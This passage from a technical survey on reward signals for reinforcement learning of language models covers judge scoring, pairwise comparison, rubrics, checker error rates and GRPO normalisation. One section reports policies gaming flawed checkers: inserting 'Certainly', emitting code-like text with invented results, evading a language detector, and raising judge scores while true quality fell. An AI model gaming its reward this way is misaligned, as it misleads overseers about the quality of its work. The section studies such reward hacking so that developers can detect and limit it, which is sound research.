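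*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge trained to write its own principles for each question, criticise the answers against those principles, and mark each answer from 1 to 10. Each time the judge is sampled, it writes new principles and gives new marks, and each answer's marks are added up. Before this step, a second model can predict which judgements are sound and discard the worse half. The table shows average scores on benchmarks for reward models.

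| Judgements | All judgements added | Worse half discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain came from the first eight judgements, and discarding the worse half helped more than increasing their number from eight to 32. The baseline of 67.9 is for one randomly sampled judgement. DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.9 with one judgement when it always chose the most likely next token, so summing the scores from 32 judgements improved on the best single judgement by only 1.1 points.

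Repeating the judgement helped an ordinary judge built on the same base model much less, raising its score from 67.0 to 67.6 with eight judgements. Repetition can't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge that gives two answers the same mark may still be able to pick the better one when it sees them together. Developers can turn such comparisons into rewards by using each answer's *win rate* against the others in its group. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a version that counts a win as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0.

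Suppose a judge gives answers A, B, C and D an 8 each when it marks them separately. When it compares them in pairs, A beats the other three, B and D tie, and both beat C. The win rates are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and D, and 0 for C, which gives GRPO advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With the separate marks, all four advantages would have been zero.

A win rate is the share of comparisons an answer wins, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. It also depends on how good the other answers are. The average win rate is one half whether all the answers are excellent or all are poor, so developers can't use the average to track the policy's progress.

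The number of pairs grows quickly with group size. Eight answers make 28 pairs, while a knockout tournament needs only 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons. If each win earns a point, one answer ends with 3 points, one with 2, two with 1 and four with 0. Half of the group still ties at 0, and a good answer may score 0 because it met the best one in the first round. Repeating the tournament with new random pairings reduces both problems.

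Pairwise judges can also favour an answer because of its position. Gondara and colleagues tested this by having judges compare an answer with itself. Two judges called a tie at least 95 per cent of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42 per cent of the time and mostly favoured the answer shown first. In a tournament where the listing order decided which answer was shown first, Nemotron picked the first of four answers 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if position had no effect. Showing each pair in both orders balances out this bias but doubles the number of judge calls.

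Comparing answers in pairs improves some judges' agreement with people and reduces others'. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's best *RewardBench* result was 90.5 per cent when choosing between two answers and 88.0 per cent when scoring them separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3 per cent against 74.2 per cent.

### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. In the standard formula, used by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward is

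r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Their rubrics contain 7.5 criteria on average. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria for avoiding common mistakes have a weight of 0.9.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. Four of the criteria are:

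| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a safe dose for the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Score on these four criteria** | | **0.67** | **0.67** |

The two answers tie, even though B leaves out the safe dose. With equal weights, n criteria allow n + 1 different scores, so these four would allow five. With unequal weights, each combination of criteria can have its own score, so four criteria allow up to 16. But the weights above allow only 10, because 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1. Changing the weight of the optional criterion to 0.25 would break the tie in A's favour.

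A judge can also grade each criterion by giving the probability that the answer meets it, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If the judge gives a probability of 80 per cent for a criterion with weight 0.7, the criterion adds its expected score, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, to the weighted total.

Like a pass rate, a rubric score has a ceiling, so answers that meet every criterion tie. Suppose each attempt has a 99 per cent chance of meeting each of seven criteria, independently of the others. In a group of eight attempts, all eight then get full marks 57 per cent of the time. Changing the criteria's weights can't break such ties, so developers have to add criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones.

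For answers that meet different criteria, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted average with a method from educational testing. They model the probability that an answer of quality z meets criterion j as

Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward is the value of z that best explains which criteria the answer met, combined with a prior that favours average quality. Among answers that meet most of the criteria, missing an easy one generally lowers the estimate more than missing a hard one. With aⱼ fixed at 1, the method separated 83 per cent of the pairs that met equal numbers of criteria on a medical dataset, and 39 per cent on a science dataset. It assumes that all criteria measure the same underlying quality,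 which may not hold if one concerns accuracy and another tone.

### How narrow each criterion should be

Splitting criteria into smaller ones gives a rubric more levels, but it can make the score less meaningful. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns against applying the rule of one thing per criterion too literally and recommends using the smallest meaningful unit. For example, if we split the safe-dose criterion into one for the amount and one for the timing, an answer that recommends taking the right amount all at once would get half credit for dangerous advice. Splitting a criterion in two also doubles its influence on the score unless the developer halves the weights.

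Specific criteria seem to help weak judges most. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of several sizes score doctor-approved answers and altered versions of them. With a rubric, every judge was more likely to prefer the approved version, and the smaller judges improved most. Policies trained with these judges showed the same pattern. They scored 25.0 to 27.9 per cent when the judge had a rubric and 22.0 to 25.4 per cent when it did not, and the largest gain, 4.7 points, came with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

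Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model both to answer questions and to write the rubrics for judging its answers. A rubric earned a higher reward if it helped a fixed 1.7-billion-parameter judge tell better answers from worse ones. Many of the "better" answers were just ones from later in training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe how the criteria began as vague instructions to be accurate and became checkable facts, such as that the answer is 144. Even a small judge can check for a number, but it will reward a wrong answer if the number in the rubric is wrong.

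The resulting policy averaged 69.3 per cent on twelve benchmarks. With the same judge, a policy trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1 averaged 66.7 per cent, and one trained on rubrics from the untrained Qwen model averaged 67.5 per cent. Shan and Shao tentatively conclude that small judges may need more precise rubrics than larger judges do.

### Do finer scores train better policies?

The results above for expected marks and repeated judging measure agreement with people or with a stronger model. Higher agreement, like higher ranking accuracy, doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *EvoLM*, a Skywork reward model scored 86.4 per cent on *RewardBench 2*, but the policy trained with it was the weakest in the comparison, averaging 59.7 per cent.

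Gondara and colleagues tested whether a judge's scoring scale matters when the judge selects training examples for a model to imitate. The judge's choice agreed with GPT-4's about 50 per cent of the time with accept/reject verdicts and 61 per cent with marks out of 100. Models trained on the selected answers generally beat models trained on randomly chosen ones, but no scale was clearly better than another. However, the experiment could not reliably detect differences in win rate smaller than about 3 to 5 points, and accept/reject did slightly worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons. Selection also uses only the top answers, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every answer in a group.

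Pairwise scoring has direct evidence from reinforcement learning. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports, using eight attempts per question. Before training, the model scored 32.1.

| Reward | Score after one epoch | Score after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate marks, average of five methods | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
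| One knockout | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Three knockouts | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Comparisons did better than separate marks on average, but the best method based on separate marks reached 50.7 after two epochs, about the same as comparing all pairs. Three knockouts beat four by 6 points after one epoch but lost by 7 after two, which suggests that results vary widely between runs. Each result comes from a single run, and the same model judged both training and the final test, so the policies may partly have learned that judge's preferences.

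For rubrics, the largest improvement came from changing the information given to the judge, not from using a longer scale. Gunjal and colleagues varied this information while training Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, with a judge that always gave a single score from 1 to 10.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Policy's score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
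| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

All four judges scored on the same ten-point scale, so the rubric helped either by making the scores more accurate or by leading the judge to use more of the scale. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score also worked better overall than using the weighted average. In a separate comparison, policies trained with only the essential criteria scored 34.9 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for full rubrics and 38.8 per cent for full rubrics without importance labels. Adding criteria therefore helped somewhat, but weighting them did not. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may favour policies trained on rubrics, although the policies improved on multiple-choice science questions too.

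Yazdani and colleagues break ties without changing the criteria. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with their method met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained with the weighted average, with one training run for each method.

Finer scores can also make training more sensitive to other parts of the reward, such as the adjustments developers often make to discourage long answers. When two answers differ only slightly in quality, a small adjustment can reverse their order. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied the same length adjustment to the same groups of answers with graded and pass/fail rewards. It reversed the sign of 11.73 per cent of advantages with graded rewards and 0.30 per cent with pass/fail ones. They propose computing advantages from quality alone, then adding a bonus for short answers whose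 advantage is already positive.

### The cost in judge calls

The methods differ widely in how often they call the judge. The table assumes a rubric with seven criteria.

| Method | Calls for 8 answers | Calls for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One mark per answer, written or expected | 8 | 16 |
| Average of eight marks per answer | 64 | 128 |
| All pairs, in one order | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, in both orders | 56 | 240 |
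| Three knockouts | 21 | 45 |
| Whole rubric in one call per answer | 8 | 16 |
| One call per criterion and answer | 56 | 112 |

An expected mark takes no more compute than a written one, but the developer needs access to the judge's token probabilities. Repeated judging takes fewer calls if the judge marks a whole group in one call, as DeepSeek-GRM can. Judging a group of eight responses eight times then takes eight calls instead of 64, though each call is longer.

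Judging only some of the criteria can also reduce the number of calls to the judge. Yazdani and colleagues pick the criteria they expect to be most informative about the current answers, and update the choice after each verdict. Their policy, trained with half the criteria, scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the weighted average of all of them.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to training time. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training took 11.5 hours with separate marks and 59.7 hours with one knockout, even though the knockout used one call fewer per question. The judge has to read at least two long reports for each comparison, and each round can start only after the previous one finishes. Training took 67.8 hours with three knockouts and 88.6 hours when all pairs were compared.

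## How much error in the score can training tolerate?

Extra judge calls, stronger judges and longer test suites all cost money, and they mostly improve accuracy. How much accuracy training needs depends on the kind of mistake. A policy can learn, if slowly, from a checker that makes many random mistakes. But if the mistakes depend on an answer's content, the policy can learn to produce answers that cause them.

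### Random mistakes by a pass/fail checker

Suppose a checker accepts a share a of the incorrect answers (false positives) and rejects a share b of the correct ones (false negatives). A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average, and an incorrect one earns a. If r is the true reward, 1 or 0, one formula covers both cases:

E[observed reward] = a + (1 − a − b) · r

The first term is the same for every answer, so it has no effect on the expected policy gradient. The second is the true reward multiplied by 1 − a − b, so the expected gradient is multiplied by the same factor. With a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and a false-negative rate of 20 per cent, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and an incorrect one 0.1, and the expected gradient is 0.7 times what it would be without errors.

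The factor 1 − a − b is called *Youden's index*. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that its sign decides whether training with GRPO improves the policy. The index is zero when the two error rates sum to one, as they do for a checker that decides by tossing a coin. They also sum to one for a checker that accepts 90 per cent of both right and wrong answers, so it is just as useless even though it rejects few correct answers. If the rates sum to more than one, the gradient reverses and training makes correct answers less likely.

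*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates from which we can calculate the index for two real checkers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its index is 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so its index is 0.50.

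The derivation assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. A checker that rejects correct answers only when they are written as decimals breaks this assumption.

### What GRPO's division changes

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation (SD) of the group's rewards, which the checker's mistakes alter. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the gradient then shrinks by

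(1 − a − b) · (SD of true rewards) / (SD of observed rewards)

With error rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the formula gives 0.70 for a problem with a pass rate of 50 per cent, but only 0.45 at a pass rate of 5 per cent, where most of the spread in the rewards comes from mistakes. The formula assumes large groups. In groups of eight, the value at a pass rate of 5 per cent is about 0.63.

Because of the division, the speed of learning also depends on the balance between false positives and false negatives. Suppose one checker's only mistake is accepting 70 per cent of incorrect answers, and another's is rejecting 70 per cent of correct ones. Both have an index of 0.3. At a pass rate of 10 per cent, the formula gives 0.20 for the first and 0.53 for the second, so false positives slow learning more. At a pass rate of 90 per cent the figures swap, and at 50 per cent they are equal.

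Checker errors also break ties. On a problem with a pass rate of 99 per cent, 92 per cent of groups of eight answers tie under a perfect checker. If the checker accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones, only 16 per cent of groups tie. Most of the extra updates point in random directions, as they do with the noise that *ReDit* adds deliberately.

### Experiments with random mistakes

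Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly reversed some of the pass-or-fail results from the unit tests. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs.

| False positives | False negatives | Youden's index | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
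| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow the index, although the collapse in the last row is larger than an index of −0.1 would suggest. Rad and colleagues note that a failing model may write longer answers. Answers over the length limit get zero even if correct, which lowers the index further.

At an index of 0.3, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives, as the formula predicts for a model that fails most problems. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false negatives did more harm when training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. Small Qwen models can solve more than half of those problems after training, so their higher pass rate may explain the different result.

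Rad and colleagues argue that random mistakes affect only the speed of learning, provided the index is positive. They calculate that training with an index of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps but eventually reaches the same accuracy. Their runs ended after two passes through the data, too early to test this. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, more attempts per problem did not close the gap with error-free training, and the benefit of adding attempts diminished sharply.

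El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, in GRPO, a KL penalty can make the gap permanent. An unreliable checker weakens the reward but not the penalty, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy. Suppose the starting pass rate is 10 per cent and the penalty's coefficient β is 0.2. By Lambert's formula, the best policy under the penalty is right 94 per cent of the time with a perfect checker, 79 per cent with an index of 0.7, and 33 per cent with an index of 0.3. With β at 0.05, all three figures are above 97 per cent.

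Mistakes seem to do less harm when they affect the whole group of attempts at a problem alike. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and used the fraction of tests passed as the reward. In some runs they reversed every test result for a random share of groups. With up to 20 per cent of groups reversed, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 reached without errors. It was 2 points lower at 30 per cent and fell substantially at 40.

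Reversing the rewards of 10 per cent of individual attempts lowered the best score further, to 86.4, compared with 89.1 when the rewards of 10 per cent of groups were reversed and 90.0 with no errors. One likely reason is that reversing individual rewards can break ties, while reversing every reward in a tied group leaves it tied. In groups of eight, a 10 per cent error rate breaks 57 per cent of ties. If all eight answers are wrong and only one is accepted, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65.

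These results come from only 90 validation problems, and the true loss at 20 per cent could be nearly 3 points. Plesner and colleagues also left the reward's penalty for omitting the code block error-free, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which reversing the rewards for 40 per cent of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were reversed.

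### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can subtract a from each observed reward and divide by 1 − a − b, so that the corrected reward equals the true reward on average. If a is 10 per cent and b is 20 per cent, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation or leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when that division is left out.

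| Model | False positives, false negatives | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30%, 40% | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30%, 40% | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |

Without the division, the correction multiplies the differences between rewards by 1/(1 − a − b), which restores their weight against the KL penalty but amplifies the noise equally. It adds no information about which answers are right, and a smaller penalty might have produced some of the same gains. Llama-3.2-1B even did better when trained on corrected rewards than on error-free ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction helped the model generalise, but the difference could be variation between runs.

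With real reward models, the error rates have to be estimated. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them on a fifth of the training problems, altering half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. The correction raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points. However, a reward model may be better or worse at detecting altered answers than at detecting the policy's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that another correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the answer key contained wrong answers that the policy tended to give.

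### Why random rewards improved some models

In a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward ignores the answer, so its index is zero and the model should have learned nothing from it. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

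One explanation is that training may have made Qwen better at recalling answers it had already memorised. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2.

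The prompt format can also make the gain from training look larger than it is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, sharply lowered the accuracy of the untuned models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without the template.

A third explanation is that GRPO's limit on each update biases random updates towards what the model already does, such as reasoning in the style of code. This may also apply to *ReDit*. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that training with this limit and random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads its choices. Gupta and Joshi cite an objection that the bias is too small to explain the gains.

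*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, from different stages of the model's earlier training, on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the results differed. They must therefore depend on the model being trained as well as on the answers and rewards.

Given these findings, a Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that training can tolerate a bad checker, unless random rewards fail to produce the same gain. The experiment by Lv and colleagues passes this test, because Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when half of the questions had reversed rewards.

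### Repeating a measurement

Some rewards are measurements, such as a program's running time, and vary when repeated. Suppose two correct programs differ in speed by 2 per cent, and single timings of the same program have a standard deviation of 5 per cent. If we average n timings of each program, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 5 · √(2/n) per cent. For the 2 per cent gap to equal two standard errors, we need

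2 = 2 · 5 · √(2/n), so n = 50

| Timings of each program | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the faster program looks faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 81% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 98% |

The number of timings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. A gap of 1 per cent would need 200 timings of each program, and a gap of 10 per cent would need only two.

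Training doesn't have to get every comparison right, because random errors tend to cancel over many attempts. The developer's choice is whether to spend computation on timing each program again or on having the policy write more programs. Let s be the standard deviation of the programs' true running times and e that of a single timing, and suppose that writing a program costs C times as much as timing it once. With n programs timed m times each, the variance of a plain policy gradient is roughly proportional to (s² + e²/m)/n, and the cost to n(C + m). For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

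m = (e/s) · √C

Repeated measurement is therefore most useful when timings are noisy, the programs are similar in speed and each program is expensive to write. With a timing error of 5 per cent, the best number of timings per program is:

| Spread of true running times | Writing costs 100 times as much as timing | Writing costs the same as timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 2 or 3 |
| 20% | 2 or 3 | 1 |

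When the spread is 2 per cent and writing a program takes a lot of computation, timing each program 25 times instead of once gives an equally reliable gradient with about a fifth of the computation. The best number of timings saves only 2 per cent of the computation when the spread is 20 per cent.

Averaging repeated timings doesn't help under GRPO when all the programs in a group are equally fast, because dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the remaining timing error back up to full size. Averaging also can't remove an error that is the same in every run, such as when one program always runs on a slower machine.

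### Mistakes that the policy can learn to cause

Many checkers make the same mistake every time. A rule that doesn't recognise 0.5 as equal to 1/2 will always reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. Judges' mistakes also overlap, so using several judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

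Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) compared random scoring mistakes with mistakes that depend on the answer. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding one kind of mistake at a time to an otherwise perfect checker.

| Mistake | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
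| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting answers in a common format did little lasting harm, because the policy learned to avoid it. Even a checker that rejected all answers in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo evaded the language detector by repeating English words.

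False positives that the policy could trigger were much worse. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned full reward by about step 50, so attempts in the same group tied and learning stalled. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the policy added it to mostly sound solutions and also stopped improving early. When the checker rewarded "python", the policy wrote code-like text followed by an invented result.

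The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it trained worse policies. Egashira and colleagues tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers and found that the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be correct. Rewarding a common phrase associated with wrong answers caused collapse. Rewarding a phrase associated with correct answers made learning level off early, even if the phrase was rare at first. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

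Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards have a negligible effect if the policy's probability of producing the affected answers is low enough. However, that probability must be below a bound that shrinks exponentially with training time, so the result gives little reassurance about long runs.

Randomness can make a scoring error harder to exploit. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it, probably because correct answers earned the reward every time.

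Language-model judges also make exploitable mistakes outside such controlled tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept phrases that typically open a solution. A policy trained against it came to output "Thought Process:" 94 per cent of the time. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2 while the judge's scores rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 87.1. But a policy doesn't find every loophole. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete tests on MBPP raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on new problems.

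Occasional use of a reliable checker can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect checker in one step out of ten let policies that had levelled off improve further. They had to use it in every second step to prevent the "python" collapse, and even then the policy usually kept producing the trigger. Retraining a judge to reject known tricks also helps, but Gupta and Joshi report that a fresh search found new tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

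Developers can look for such weaknesses before training by rewriting answers in ways that have a known effect on correctness, such as changing 1/2 to 0.5. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) applied 43 kinds of changes to answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four widely used checkers. It analyses the verdicts by category, because a checker with a low overall error rate can still consistently misjudge one kind of answer. Error rates can also change as the policy changes, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

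## When does a finer score make training worse?

A finer score can harm training when it records differences that aren't differences in quality. GRPO increases this risk because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four answers are equally good, and a reward model gives them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four answers ranging from useless to excellent, with scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, would get almost exactly the same advantages. An accurate pass/fail checker would have given the equally good answers the same score, so the group would have had no effect on the policy.

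### Small differences, large advantages

With pass/fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can't amplify differences very much. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can scale up one group at most 1.51 times as much as another. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which concerns language models that recommend items, derives this limit and shows that it doesn't hold for fractional rewards. In that paper, the reward depended on the share of people who had named an item. If only one list in a group contains an item that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 named the item or all 40 did. In one run with this reward, the KL divergence from the starting policy rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. This seems to be a worst case, because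 a run with a different model and a control on length trained normally.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the problem by treating each reward as true quality plus random error. The variance of a group's rewards is then roughly

Var(quality) + Var(error)

Suppose the scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt, while the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 on one prompt and 0.05 on another. Error then makes up 10 per cent of the score variance on the first prompt and 80 per cent on the second. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change those shares, but it gives both groups equal influence on the update. Without it, the advantages on the second prompt would be only about a third as large as those on the first. The division therefore gives extra influence to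 the groups with the least useful training signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of scoring error, the minimum noise in GRPO's gradient is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

### Leaving out the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's mean and leave out the division. Li and colleagues tried this while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model. The win rate rose from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent on creative writing prompts. The policy's answers also became slightly more varied. On mathematics problems with a pass/fail reward, the change made little difference.

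With pass/fail rewards, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation is predictable. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, this division makes training maximise 2 arcsin √p instead of the pass rate p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50 per cent and about 10 at 1 or 99 per cent. A small gain in pass rate on a very easy or very hard problem therefore counts about five times as much as the same gain on a medium one. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, gives every gain equal weight.

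*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward without the division. But training was maximising that same reward, so the result shows faster optimisation, not necessarily better answers.

Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make training worse when the reward has several parts. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to call tools from a reward that combined correctness with proper formatting. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76 per cent of the time, with an accuracy of 30.2 per cent. Without the division, the model never produced the correct format, and its accuracy was slightly lower, at 29.3 per cent. Normalising each part of the reward separately before combining them gave the best results, with the correct format 81 per cent of the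 time and an accuracy of 32.8 per cent.

A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. All groups then share one scale, so a group whose scores are nearly tied has little influence. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common techniques for training reasoning models, found this more robust than dividing by each group's own standard deviation. In the recommendation experiments, batch-wide division also kept training with fractional rewards stable, but per-group division gave better results with a 2-billion-parameter model.

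Small differences in score are sometimes real, and a developer may want to enlarge them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the example of a program that measures how closely a text matches a reference. An answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9, so the gap between them nearly disappears when the developer combines this score with others. The paper's method first stretches such scores within each group, but never moves a whole group across the threshold for acceptable quality, so a group of failures can't earn full credit just because one of them failed by less. Stretching makes sense for a measurement that a program can repeat exactly, but a learned reward model's small gaps are less trustworthy, and stretching them would make the amplification worse.

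### When equal answers get different scores

Leaving out the division reduces the effect of small differences in a reward model's scores but doesn't eliminate it. Viswanathan and colleagues call a reward with low specificity *oversensitive*. They also measure *discriminative ability*, the share of unequal pairs in which the better answer scores higher. Both measures count any gap up to a tolerance ε as a tie.

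Their Wimbledon example shows how a lack of specificity affects an update. The table lists the scores a Skywork reward model gave to seven answers and the advantages GRPO would compute if those answers formed one group.

| Answer | Won in 2019 | Score | Advantage | Advantage if right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | +1.39 | +0.63 |
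| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | +1.34 | +0.63 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | +0.52 | +0.63 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | −0.38 | +0.63 |
| Jack Sock | – | −18.8 | −0.81 | −1.58 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | −0.87 | +0.63 |
| Martina Hingis | – | −21.9 | −1.20 | −1.58 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won their title together, but the scores for these two answers differ by 6.5 points. Cabal and Farah also won as a pair, but training would make both answers less likely. ArmoRM did worse on the full set of eight answers, with a discriminative ability of 58 per cent and a specificity of 19 per cent.

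A reward model can be oversensitive even if it never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Suppose quality comes in whole levels (0, 1, 2 and so on) and the score is

r = s · level + error

where the error is equally likely to be anywhere between −s/2 and s/2. The scores for level 1 then lie between 0.5s and 1.5s, and those for level 2 lie between 1.5s and 2.5s. These ranges don't overlap, so the better answer always scores higher. But two answers at the same level have separate errors from a continuous range, and the chance that those errors are identical is zero. With no tolerance, discriminative ability is 100 per cent and specificity is 0.

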